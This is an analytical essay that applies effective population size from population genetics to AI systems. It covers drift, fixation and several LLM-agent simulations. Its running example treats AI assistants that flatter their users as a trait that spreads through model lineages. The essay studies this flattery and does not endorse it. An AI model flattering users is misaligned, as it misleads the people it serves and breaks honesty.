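# The effective population size of AI systems when a few model lineages run in many copies

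## Drift, selection and the number of individuals

Effective population size is a measure from population genetics, the study of how inherited traits become more or less common over generations. It describes how much chance affects which traits spread. When few individuals reproduce, a trait can spread or die out because its carriers happened to leave many offspring or none. These accidents mostly cancel out when many individuals reproduce, so small advantages start to affect the outcome. The effective size is often far smaller than the actual number of individuals.

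Suppose a million AI assistants are running, all descended from five models that three companies trained and run. Some of the assistants flatter their users. Will the habit spread because it gives them an advantage, or could it spread by luck? Standard models of evolution can be used to answer that kind of question, but they require a population size, N, and here N could be a million, five or three. There is a case for each, and the predictions are very different.

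### Models, copies and traits

A language model is mostly a large file of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it responds to an input. Developers set the weights by training, a long and expensive process of adjusting them until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. A model trained from scratch is a *base model*. Copies of the finished file are exact and cost almost nothing. *Fine-tuning* means training a copy a little further on a smaller set of examples, which produces a *variant*, a model with slightly different weights and somewhat different behavior. Developers also make variants by compressing a model or merging two. A base model and all its descendants form a *lineage*.

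*Deployment* is putting a model into service. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own context (the text it is working on) and sometimes its own stored memory. Instances of one model have identical weights and differ only in what has happened to them since they started. Developers periodically replace their deployed models with newer ones, and the interval between replacements, the *release cycle*, can serve as a generation for traits held in the weights.

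Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and selection, and AI systems have all three. Variants behave differently, a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent model's behavior, and developers and customers copy some models more than others because of how they behave.

The mathematics of drift and selection also applies outside genetics. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, interpret the same equations either as successful types leaving more offspring or as individuals imitating whoever is doing well. Blythe and McKane, in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, apply one family of models to genes, to the trees in a forest and to the variants of a vowel in a speech community. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* applies the concept of effective size itself to culture, which is probably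 the closest parallel to the AI case. However, developers often change an AI system's traits on purpose, whereas genetic mutation is undirected. The models below can treat such an edit as the arrival of a new variant, but they don't predict which edits developers will choose to make.

### Two procedures with chance in them

The oldest model of a finite population is the Wright–Fisher process, which Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced independently around 1930. Blythe and McKane describe it as drawing balls from a bag. To build the next generation:

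1. Pick one individual at random from the current generation.
2. Copy it.
3. Put the copy in the next generation.
4. Return the original, so that it may be picked again.
5. Repeat until the next generation has N members, then discard the old one.

*Drift* is random change in the frequency of a trait from one generation to the next. If one of five assistants flatters, and flattery does not affect which assistants get copied, each copy has a 4/5 chance of coming from an assistant that does not flatter. The next generation of five therefore has no flatterers with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 0.33. If 200 of a thousand assistants flatter, the share is also 20%, but the next generation will typically have between about 187 and 213 flatterers, and the chance of losing the trait in one generation is negligible. The typical change in one generation is the square root of x(1 − x)/N, where x is the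 trait's current share and N is the number of assistants. This is 18 percentage points for the five assistants and 1.3 for the thousand.

Without new variants, drift eventually leaves every individual with the same version of a trait, a state called *fixation*. For a neutral trait (one with no effect on copying), Blythe and McKane derive the probability of fixation from the expected number of carriers, which stays the same from one generation to the next. The actual number must end at either zero or N, the population size, so a version that starts with n carriers reaches fixation with probability n/N. A single neutral newcomer therefore takes over with probability 1/N.

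Selection changes the first step by making each individual's chance of being picked proportional to its *fitness* (its tendency to get copied), rather than equal for all.

The Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, replaces individuals one at a time. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, break it into three steps:

1. Select one individual, with probability proportional to its fitness.
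2. Let it produce one identical offspring.
3. Put the offspring in the place of an individual chosen at random.

The Moran process also keeps the population at N, but it replaces one individual per step. It therefore takes about N steps to replace as many individuals as one Wright–Fisher generation does, and Blythe and McKane warn that many authors call a single step a "generation". For AI systems, the Wright–Fisher process resembles a release day when every old model is retired at once, while the Moran process is closer to customers switching one by one. Traulsen and Hauert note that the two processes behave much alike under weak selection, but the Moran process has the advantage that its fixation probabilities can be calculated exactly.

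### The same story without chance

Much of evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when success depends on what others are doing, uses neither procedure. It uses the *replicator equation*:

dx/dt = x (f − F)

Here x is the share of the population that has some strategy, f is that strategy's fitness and F is the population's average fitness. A strategy's share shrinks if its fitness is below average and grows if it is above, growing faster the further above average it is. In a game, f depends on the current mix of strategies, so a strategy's advantage can change sign as it spreads.

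N appears nowhere in this equation. Traulsen and colleagues derive it by starting from one-at-a-time copying and letting the population grow. The change per unit of time splits into a systematic part, which comes from fitness differences, and a random part, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At infinite N only the systematic part remains. (Starting from the Moran process, they get a version of the equation with an extra division by average fitness. With a single population that alters the speed of change and leaves the resting points where they were.)

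Traulsen and Hauert simulate a population in which 20% of individuals start with a strategy that does better than its rival against every opponent, and they repeat the run 100,000 times. With 10,000 individuals, the runs stay close together and follow the replicator equation. With 100, the average still moves towards the better strategy, but the runs soon spread apart, and they would spread even faster with only five individuals.

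### What N does to a small advantage

In a Moran process with a single new variant, let r be the variant's fitness relative to that of every other individual. If r = 1.1, the variant is 10% more likely than any given rival to be copied next.

For the number of carriers to rise by one, a carrier must reproduce and a non-carrier must make way. For the number to fall, a non-carrier must reproduce and a carrier must make way. Both events involve one individual of each kind, so the head counts cancel and only fitness separates their probabilities: a rise is r times as likely as a fall, however many carriers exist at the moment. The number of carriers therefore takes a random walk with a constant bias, and it stops at 0 or N. Following the method in Traulsen and Hauert, the probability that one newcomer ends at N is

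1 / (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N))

For N = 5 and r = 1.1, the sum is 1 + 0.909 + 0.826 + 0.751 + 0.683 = 4.17, and the newcomer takes over with probability 1/4.17, or 0.24. The table gives this probability for other values of N, along with the probabilities for a neutral newcomer and one 10% worse than its rivals.

| N | 10% better (r = 1.1) | Neutral (r = 1) | 10% worse (r = 0.9) |
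|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.001 | effectively 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.091 | 0.000001 | effectively 0 |

The better variant's fixation probability falls from 0.24 to 0.091 as the population grows, because a newcomer among five is already a fifth of the population and has only four others to displace. Its probability should be compared with that of the neutral newcomer in the same row. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), a paper on strategic behaviour in queues, states the usual convention that selection favours a strategy when its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Relative to 1/N, a 10% advantage multiplies a newcomer's fixation probability by 1.2 when N is 5, by 91 when N is 1,000 and by about 91,000 when N is a million.

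As N grows, the probability falls toward 1 − 1/r, here 0.091, a limit that *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) derives from the biased random walk. It falls no further because the main risk to a lone carrier is dying out in its first few steps, which can easily happen even in a large population. Most improvements that start from one copy are therefore lost, but those that get past the first few dozen copies are nearly certain to take over. With fifty copies among a thousand, the probability is 0.99.

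That also shows where the replicator equation goes wrong. If 20% of the population carries the better variant, the equation predicts that its share will always rise to 100%. With 200 carriers among a thousand, this is right in practice, since the chance that the variant dies out under the Moran process is about five in a billion. With one carrier among five, that chance is 0.76.

In a population of five, a variant that is 10% worse at getting copied takes over about one time in six (right-hand column), only slightly less often than a neutral one. At N = 1,000 this effectively never happens. If the million assistants behave like a population of five, the market's preferences only weakly affect which traits spread, and traits that nobody would have picked can become universal by chance.

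A trait's spread is therefore weaker evidence of an advantage when the population is small. Suppose that flattery started in one model and has since spread to every model. In a population of a thousand, this outcome is 91 times as probable if flattery had a 10% advantage as if it was neutral, so it would be strong evidence that flattery was advantageous. In a population of five, it is only 1.2 times as probable, which is close to no evidence.

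This assumes that r stays fixed while the variant spreads. When payoffs depend on what other individuals do, the formula holds only in special cases, such as when switching strategy brings the same gain against every opponent.

### Where effective size came from

In real populations, individuals do not all have equal odds of becoming parents. Sewall Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, introduced effective size so that the simple model, which assumes equal odds, could still be used. The effective size is the value of N that makes the model's drift match the real population's.

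Wright came to evolution from animal breeding. He had studied inbreeding in guinea pigs at the U.S. Bureau of Animal Industry and tried to formulate principles for livestock breeders. A herd of one bull and a hundred cows shows the difficulty well, because every calf gets half its genes from the same father. The standard correction for unequal numbers of males and females is four times their product, divided by their sum. Here it gives 400/101, so these 101 animals drift about as fast as an ideal herd of four.

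Wright wanted to weigh the causes of evolution against one another. In *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, the text of a lecture to mathematicians, Wright (1942) complains that verbal discussion tends to turn into championing one factor or another. He instead measured mutation, migration, selection and what he called "accidents of sampling" by the change that each produces in the frequency of a gene. The accidents depend on N, so the comparison is only as good as the value used for N. He also had a larger theory that species progress most steadily when they consist of many small, partly separate groups, in which chance can dislodge a merely adequate combination of genes. Biologists still dispute whether that happens much in nature, but effective size has proved useful without the larger theory.

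The lecture also lists reasons why the effective number is often much smaller than the apparent one. Only individuals that reach maturity count. If numbers go up and down in cycles, the low points matter more than the high ones. And N falls when some parents leave many more mature offspring than others. Each has an obvious counterpart among AI systems: fine-tuned variants that nobody ever builds on, markets that shrink to a few models at every release, and base models with thousands of descendants. It would be surprising if the right N for the assistants were anywhere near a million. Whether it is five is harder to tell, and takes some work:

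1. Decide what counts as one individual, given the trait in question.
2. Calculate the effective size from how unequally those individuals leave copies.
3. Measure how many lineages are in use, which is a separate number.
4. Allow for copies that act alike.
5. Allow for traits that travel as a package with other traits.
6. Allow for the occasional base model that founds a large part of the next generation.
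7. Treat developers as separate groups that exchange models.
8. Allow for numbers that grow, shrink or turn over all at once.
9. Check whether the replicator equation will do for a population of the resulting size.
10. Check whether the finite models break down too.
11. Put the pieces together for one whole market.

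## Deciding what counts as one individual

In the Wright–Fisher model, N is both the number of places in the next generation and the number of separate draws that fill them. Drift depends on the number of draws. Suppose someone fills a million places by drawing five members of the old generation at random and making 200,000 copies of each. If a fifth of the old generation carried a trait, the trait's share will typically move by 18 percentage points, just as it would in a population of five. With a million separate draws, it would typically move by 0.04 points.

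So for the purpose of counting N, an individual is whatever one independent draw fills. Finding it takes four steps:

1. Name the trait.
2. Find where it sits. It could be in the model's weights, in the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), in a tool that the model can call, or in the memory of an *agent* (a model set to work on a task over many steps).
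3. Identify the event that makes another copy of it.
4. Count the people or programs that decide, independently of one another, what to copy.

One habit can be several traits, each copied in a different way. An assistant may flatter because its training rewarded praise, because a customer's system prompt asks for warmth, or because its own notes record that compliments worked last time. Weights pass to a new model when a developer trains it from an old one. A prompt spreads when one customer borrows another's wording, and it can survive a change of model. A tool spreads as customers install it, though its maker can alter it for all of them with one update. Notes spread when one agent reads another's. The LessWrong writer bturtel says AI models "are–or embed–replicators", using Richard Dawkins's word for anything the world makes copies of. The word "embed" is useful because the thing that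 spreads may be something the model carries rather than the model itself.

### The case for each candidate

The obvious candidate for the individual is the instance. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) counts instances, so population size in its model measures computing power rather than the number of deployed models. An instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. The economic reasoning is that instances bring in revenue and attention, which can pay for more instances. If each customer buys more of whatever worked for them, copying happens through many small, separate decisions.

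The same paper describes the assumption as most natural when instances are independently deployed copies. It notes that some events hit a whole lineage at once, such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, an energy shock, or a coordinated shutdown. An appendix covers the extreme case in which all the instances of a lineage act together, so that a lineage of a thousand instances supplies only one draw.

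The case for counting each instance as an individual is stronger when instances have memory. Fresh instances of one model are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. Once agents keep notes, they begin to differ and can pass those differences on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes this as Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of characteristics that a parent acquired during its life. In AI, the inherited characteristic is a learned improvement passed to later models or agents.

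The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a setup in which this could happen. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of the task's performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If one agent found a useful method and the others adopted it from the forum, N for that method could be as high as nine. For a trait in the weights, N would be one, assuming all nine agents ran the same model. Nine is a high estimate even for the method, because one post can reach the other eight agents at once and copies of one model will tend to judge it alike.

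Fine-tuned variants are the natural unit when many people build on one another's models. Someone downloads a published model, trains it further and publishes the result, and the next person chooses which version to start from. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses this structure. Its N counts models, each with its own set of beliefs. A lottery weighted by fitness picks a parent for each model in the next generation. The child copies the parent's beliefs, and random mutation may then replace a few of them. This is essentially the Wright–Fisher process with selection and mutation.

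The lottery makes one draw per model, but real developers need not. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that an *operator*, its term for whoever runs a population of models (a laboratory, a company or an automated pipeline), can control both selection and which models merge with which. A pipeline that produces 500 variants from one parent has chosen a parent only once, so the 500 count as one individual for any trait they inherited from that parent.

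*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for counting whole trained models and their lineages as individuals. It treats training a single model as development, like the growth of one organism. Evolution begins with finished, frozen models, which people copy, modify, deploy, use to train successors, or abandon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws a similar line between training and selection. The case for counting this way is strongest when a trait comes from base training and fine-tuning seldom removes it. Every variant then carries the trait, so making more variants doesn't change how many versions of it exist.

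"Lineage" has a broader and a narrower sense here. *Task Ecologies* also counts a model retrained with a different architecture, data or objective as a descendant if it inherits something substantial, such as the training recipe or the dataset. A company's entire series of base models could then be one lineage. In the narrower sense used for the five base models, each new base model starts its own lineage.

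That wider inheritance is the argument for counting developers. Some traits outlast individual base models because they come from the company's methods, such as how it filters training data, what it tells the people who rate answers, and what it writes in its guidelines. Staff make these decisions once for all the company's models, and companies copy one another through hiring and published papers. With three companies, N is three, and a larger number would be hard to defend for something like a company policy on how much praise an assistant should give.

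### One market, several population sizes

Each of these units can be the right one to count in the same market. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million assistants, five base models and three companies, 200 firms have each fine-tuned a variant and 10,000 customers write their own system prompts. The population size for the flattery could then be 1,000,000, 10,000, 200, 5 or 3, depending on the unit.

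| Source of the flattery | What copies it | Who decides | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's training guidelines | One company adopts another's approach | Companies | 3 |
| Base training | A developer builds a successor from the model | Developers, separately for each model | 5 |
| Fine-tuning | A firm picks a variant to build on | Fine-tuning firms | 200 |
| A customer's system prompt | A customer borrows another's wording | Customers | 10,000 |
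| An agent's notes | An agent adopts another's note | Agents | up to 1,000,000 |

If the habit is neutral and starts in one place, its chance of taking over is one in three in the top row and one in a million in the bottom row. The counts in the table are starting values, and most of the later corrections lower them. For example, the five base models give five draws only if developers decide about each successor separately. If a company with two models builds both successors from the better one, those two places count as one draw.

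N is also harder to define for a trait in the weights because two groups of people affect its spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists developers, consumers and regulators among those whose choices influence which models end up in use, banned or copied. If 10,000 customers choose independently among the models on sale, chance will barely change the share whose assistant flatters them. Developers choose what the next models inherit, and there are only five such choices, or three. N is therefore 10,000 for usage this year and about five for what the models will be like after several release cycles.

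The copying event also sets the length of a generation, which can matter as much as N. In a Wright–Fisher population, two members of a new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N. The chance that two randomly chosen members carry different versions of a neutral trait therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/N each generation. With five base models that developers replace once a year, it shrinks by 20% in a year. If one large customer runs 10,000 agents, and each agent replaces a habit in its notes every hour with that of a randomly chosen agent, the chance shrinks by 58% over the year's 8,760 generations. Drift is faster in the notes, even though N is two thousand times as large. Real agents would surely swap habits less often than that, but a large N does not by itself make drift negligible over a year.

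### 512 users, in games of 4 or 64

The size of a population is easy to confuse with the number of players in one game, because game theorists often write both as n. The simulation by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, keeps them apart. It has 512 users, each with an assistant. A user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to be either Collective or Selfish. The researchers had the models write their strategies in advance, first in words and then as computer code, so that the games could run without consulting a model at every move. Each generation has four stages:

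1. The assistants play in randomly formed groups until each has played four games.
2. Each user looks at one other user, picked at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other user's payoff minus one's own, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Each user's model, and separately the attitude, has a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Anyone whose setup has changed gets a fresh strategy, drawn from those that the new model wrote for the new attitude.

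A user copies an equally successful peer with probability 0.5. The probability rises to 0.525 if the peer is ahead by 0.1 and falls to 0.475 if the peer is behind by 0.1. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.105, so a lead of a tenth of the payoff scale biases copying about as much as a 10% fitness advantage does in the Moran process.

The incentives depend on whether groups have 4 or 64 players. In the public goods game, a player can keep 1 unit or contribute it, and a contributed unit is doubled and split equally among the whole group. A contributor therefore gets back 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, Collective users made up 40% of the population with groups of four and 11% with groups of 64. Welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, was 65% with the small groups and 4% with the large ones. In a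 game about harvesting a shared resource, it was 91% with the small groups and 15% with the large ones. The population was always 512 and the copying rule was the same, so differences in drift cannot explain these results. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to lucky matching, since a group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective assistants and can then do very well.

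The four steps give an N of 512 for this simulation. The trait is a pairing of model and attitude, which each user chooses as part of a setup. It spreads by imitation, and the 512 users decide separately. The simulation could represent several hundred small businesses that choose and instruct their own assistants, compare results and switch freely. Willis and colleagues note that they left out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which affect real businesses. N would be one if a single head office chose the assistant for all 512 users.

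The simulation represents a large census with few lineages well. At the end of the public goods game with groups of 64, 73% of users had GPT-5.4 Mini, so a single update by OpenAI would have changed nearly three-quarters of the assistants at once. The figure of 512 cannot stand for models, because there are only three. It cannot stand for strategies either, because a user who copies a successful neighbor gets a new draw from the pool rather than the neighbor's code, so an unusually good piece of code cannot spread.

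### A hundred imitators beside five fixed models

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, compared a population of 100 with five language models that did not form a population. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each model played only copies of itself, ten rounds at a time, for 10,000 games in all. The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which in theory should not affect play.

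For comparison, they calculated what would happen among 100 individuals (Z = 100) who imitate each other in pairs. Each individual follows one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the opponent's last move, or keep a move that worked and change one that did not. New rules appear so rarely that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The payoff factor does matter here, because imitators respond to the size of the payoff gap, so a larger factor makes selection stronger. Always-defect accounted for 27% of the long-run population at the smallest factor and practically all of it at factors of 100 and above. In the language models' games, play that most resembled always-defect fell from 44% at the smallest factor to 28% at the largest.

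This mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the prediction failed, because the two sides differ in more than the players. The language models' games involve no copying. A model that does badly keeps playing, so there is no copying event to identify in the third step and no N to choose. Han and colleagues call the comparison a constructed contrast between selection among rules and fixed agents, not a test. The Z of 100 could stand for a hundred firms that each give their negotiating agent one of four standing instructions and occasionally adopt a competitor's, but it couldn't stand for the five models.

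They also repeated the calculation with populations of 50, 200 and 500, and with other selection strengths and error rates. Always-defect gained from larger payoffs in all 80 combinations. This supports the result for a hundred firms, but it does not extend to a population of five. When only the two unconditional rules compete, with the original payoffs, the main calculation's selection strength and no mistakes, a lone cooperator among 99 defectors has practically no chance of taking over. Among four defectors it succeeds about 6% of the time, and in the long run a population of five would spend around 13% of its time fully cooperative.

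### Two copies of each of twelve strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did let language models multiply. Their main tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were hand-written rules, and the other two were models from Google and OpenAI. In each of five phases every agent played the prisoner's dilemma against every other, which makes 276 matches. The researchers then set the numbers for the next phase:

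1. Divide a strategy's average score per move by the mean for all surviving strategies.
2. Square the result and multiply it by the strategy's current number of copies.
3. Round to the nearest whole number.
4. Add copies of the best strategy or remove copies of the worst until the total is 24 again.

In the harshest version, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, which left little time for retaliation. Google's Gemini went from two copies to 16, while OpenAI's model had disappeared by the third phase. When the chance of ending was 25%, the newer models and all ten rules still had two copies each at the end.

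Payne and Alloui-Cros read the second result as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies, but rounding alone may explain it. Two copies become three only if the unrounded figure reaches 2.5, which takes a score about 12% above the mean, and they drop to one only if the score is more than 13% below. The copy numbers didn't change, so every strategy stayed within that range. A strategy with a steady 10% advantage would not have gained a copy, however many phases they ran.

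There is also no drift in the copying, because the same scores always produce the same next generation. The matches do involve chance, since they have random lengths and some random moves. In a Wright–Fisher population of 24, a strategy with two copies has a 12% chance of leaving no descendants after one generation, even if it is as good as the rest, so one or two of the twelve strategies would typically disappear in the first generation.

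The 24 is a number of places, all filled by one formula. The closest real counterpart is probably a single company that runs 24 agents and redivides the places by score after each review. The company can have bad luck with its scores, but it doesn't make 24 independent decisions, so the tournaments are poor evidence of how much luck would matter in a market where 24 buyers chose separately. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of their four core versions only once, so their results do not show how much the outcome would vary between runs. There were also few lineages, and all 16 of Gemini's copies in the harshest tournament were the same model.

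## Calculating effective size from unequal reproduction

Suppose ten firms each run one fine-tuned assistant. At the next release, each firm picks one of the current ten and builds its new assistant from a copy. One old assistant gets six copies, another gets two, two more get one each, and the other six get none. N is ten because the ten firms chose separately. But if they had picked at random, some assistant would get six or more copies in only about one in 700 releases. The assistants therefore probably had unequal chances of being copied, which makes drift faster than it would be if their chances were equal. The effective size measures how much faster, and we can calculate it from the copy numbers alone.

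### The chance that two copies share a parent

The ten new assistants form 45 pairs. The six copies of the most popular assistant form 15 of those pairs, and the two copies of the second most popular form one more. The chance that two randomly chosen new assistants have the same parent is therefore 16/45, or 0.356. In a Wright–Fisher population of size N this chance is 1/N, so the ten assistants match a population of 45/16, or 2.8. This number is the *inbreeding effective size*, which describes how fast the members of a population become descendants of the same few ancestors.

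Suppose N parents leave k copies each on average, and v is the variance of the copy numbers (their average squared distance from k). Counting pairs in the same way gives

inbreeding Ne = (Nk − 1) / (k − 1 + v/k)

In the example, k is 1 and v is (25 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 6 × 1)/10 = 3.2, so Ne is 9/3.2, which is again 2.8.

The *variance effective size* describes how far chance moves a trait's share from one generation to the next:

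variance Ne = (N − 1)k² / v

Suppose two of the ten old assistants flatter, and the firms' choices are unrelated to flattery. The flatterers could then be any two of the ten, and might have eight copies between them or none. Their share typically changes by the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/2.8, or 24 percentage points, compared with 13 in a Wright–Fisher population of ten.

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, derive both formulas for traits that each learner takes from a single role model, much as a copied AI model takes its weights from a single parent. If the population stays the same size, k is 1 and both formulas reduce to

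Ne = (N − 1) / v

A Wright–Fisher lottery has an expected v of 1 − 1/N, which gives Ne = N, as it should.

The calculation is the same whether one assistant got six copies because it was better, cheaper or just lucky, as long as the reason is unrelated to the trait in question. Wright allowed for this in 1931 when he wrote that offspring numbers vary "either through selection or merely accidental causes" (quoted in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*).

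### How much inequality matters

Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, calculates the inbreeding effective size for ten parents with 75 offspring in total. The paper is about wild animals, which have two parents, but the formula is the same for copies, which have one parent.

| Offspring left by each of the ten parents | Inbreeding effective size |
|---|---|
| 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 9.7 |
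| 15, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 6.8 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5.3 |
| 25, 25, 25, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.1 |
| 50, 19, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| 50, 25, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 |

In the top row, the most successful parent has four times as many offspring as the least successful, but this barely reduces the effective size. Effective size falls a long way only when a few parents produce most of the next generation. The number of parents with any offspring is a poor guide to effective size. Eight parents contribute in the fifth row and only two in the last, yet the effective sizes are almost the same.

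In the earlier example of a million places filled from just five parents, v is 199,999 and the formula gives 5.

If the odds of being copied are known in advance, Ne can be estimated with Waples's approximation for a lottery with unequal odds, Ne = N/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the parents' odds divided by their mean. For example, if firms are ten times as likely to pick one of the ten assistants as any of the other nine, c² is 2.0 and Ne is 3.3. Waples points out that deaths can be random without being independent, as when a predator finds a nest and eats all the siblings. The same thing happens when a developer withdraws a base model and every variant of it that the developer hosts. Such losses raise v and lower Ne.

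Effective size can also be larger than N. If a company updates each of its 200 variants by training one successor from it, every variant leaves exactly one successor, so v is zero and there is no drift. Sagitov and Jagers (2005), in *The Coalescent Effective Size of Age-Structured Populations*, note that Ne has no upper limit in populations with one parent per offspring, because v can be arbitrarily close to zero. Deffner and colleagues cite a survey of plants and animals in which the ratio of effective to census size ranged from 0.19 in a pine species to 3.69 in a mosquito species. For humans, they cite a genetic effective size of around 10,000 and a census size of almost 8 billion.

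The Moran process, which replaces one individual at a time, has an effective size of about N/2, as Sagitov and Jagers show. By chance, some members survive for many steps and reproduce several times, while others are replaced before they reproduce. The number of lifetime offspring therefore has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 2. Per full turnover, a market drifts twice as fast when customers switch one by one at random as when they all choose again on the same day.

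With very few models, copy numbers from a single release are weak evidence about each model's underlying odds of being copied. If five models have equal odds, the correct effective size is 5. But in 38% of releases, one model leaves two copies, three leave one each and one leaves none, and the formula gives 10. In another 4%, each model leaves exactly one copy and the formula gives infinity. Averaging v over several releases before dividing is safer.

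### Two models with 500 copies each

The inbreeding and variance sizes can differ greatly when the population grows or shrinks. Suppose there are only two base models, and developers make exactly 500 variants from each. Then N is 2, k is 500 and v is 0. The inbreeding size is 999/499, or about 2. The variance size is unbounded because its denominator is zero.

Both answers are right. Two randomly chosen variants have the same parent almost half the time, as they would in a population of two. If one of the base models has a hidden flaw that fine-tuning doesn't remove, 500 variants have it. But the flaw's share is 50% both before and after the copying, and random copying would reliably leave a share unchanged only in a very large population.

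The inbreeding and variance sizes still differ when the copying is less exact. If the developer of each of the 1,000 variants picks one of the two base models by tossing a coin, the expected v is 250, the inbreeding size is 2 and the variance size is 1,000. In general, when each copy's parent is chosen at random, the inbreeding size is the number of parents and the variance size is the number of copies. If 1,000 variants instead shrink to two, the inbreeding size is large because the two survivors probably have different parents, but the variance size is tiny because a trait's share can jump to 0, 50 or 100%.

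### Effective size in the long run

Copy numbers from one release cover only one generation. Two further definitions concern what happens over many.

The *eigenvalue effective size* describes how fast variation disappears in the long run. For every possible number of carriers, write down the probability of every possible number in the next generation. Applying this table again and again gives the chance that the trait has neither taken over nor died out. Eventually that chance shrinks by the same factor, λ, each generation, where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue below 1. In a Wright–Fisher population λ is 1 − 1/N, so the effective size of any other population is 1/(1 − λ). (Hössjer (2014), in *On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations*, has an extra factor of two because the organisms there carry two copies of each gene.)

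If the ten firms repeat their pattern of 6, 2, 1, 1 and six zeros at every release, with the counts assigned to assistants at random each time, λ is 0.64. After five releases, the chance that two randomly chosen assistants differ in a neutral trait falls to 11% of its starting value. In a Wright–Fisher population of ten, it would be 59%.

The *coalescent effective size* comes from tracing lines of descent backward until they meet in a common ancestor. In a large Wright–Fisher population, any two lines take N generations to meet on average. With more lines, there are more pairs that could meet, so the average wait for the next meeting among j lines is 2N/(j(j − 1)) generations. Ten lines take about 1.8N generations to reach a single ancestor, and for more than half of that time only two lines are left. This random family tree is called Kingman's coalescent. If another population has the same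 kind of tree but reaches each meeting c times as fast, its coalescent effective size is N/c.

In a large population of constant size, where every member has the same prospects in advance, all four definitions give about (N − 1)/v. *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* explains that the definitions agree so often because the Wright–Fisher model has only one parameter, N. Every prediction of the model depends on N, so one measurement from a real population is enough to work out which N would have produced it in the model. The four definitions start from different measurements, and they agree if the real population resembles the model in all of those respects.

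The coalescent size is a poor tool for base models because Kingman's tree allows only two lines to meet at a time. When five models are traced back one generation in a Wright–Fisher population of five, more than one line disappears 58% of the time. Eriksson, Mehlig and colleagues (2009) found in *Sample genealogies and genetic variation in populations of variable size* that Kingman's approximation mostly works very well down to a few hundred individuals, so it is probably usable for a couple of hundred fine-tuning firms.

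### Copying from a few, from the majority and from neighbors

Copy numbers are often unavailable, but something may be known about how people decide whom to copy. Deffner and colleagues simulated several ways of deciding in a population of 1,000 people, each with one version of a cultural trait:

1. Each member of a new generation copies the trait of someone in the previous one. Occasionally, a member invents a new version instead.
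2. The simulation runs with purely random copying until diversity settles down.
3. The copying rule changes, and the simulation runs for another 300 generations.
4. In each generation, the researchers count how many people copied each individual and calculate Ne from the mean and variance.

They ran every setting 1,000 times. They also recorded diversity, both as the number of different versions and as the chance that two randomly chosen people have different versions.

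In *one-to-many transmission*, only R people, drawn at random in each generation, can serve as role models. Two learners then copy the same person with probability 1/R, so Ne is R, whatever the census size. If everyone learns from one person, Ne is 1. If the 10,000 customers who write their own system prompts all borrow from 20 randomly chosen prompts that a newsletter reprints each month, Ne is 20.

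The 20 prompts must be newly drawn from the customers each time. If the newsletter reprinted the same prompts forever, their wordings could not be lost through drift, however often the customers copied them.

Under *conformity*, people copy a common version more often than its share of the population would suggest. Deffner and colleagues raise each version's count to a power, 1.5 in the conformist runs, before turning the counts into probabilities. A version with 60% of the population then attracts 65% of learners. When conformity began, Ne fell at once because people with popular versions had far more imitators than everyone else. It recovered quickly, returning to about 1,000 once nearly everyone had the same version and no one had an advantage. An effective size measured after one version has taken over a market can therefore be high even though copying was very unequal while that version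 spread.

The dip in Ne implies extra drift in other traits that people pick up from the same role models, not in the popular version. The variance formula assumes that copying is unrelated to the trait, but the popular version was spreading because of a systematic push.

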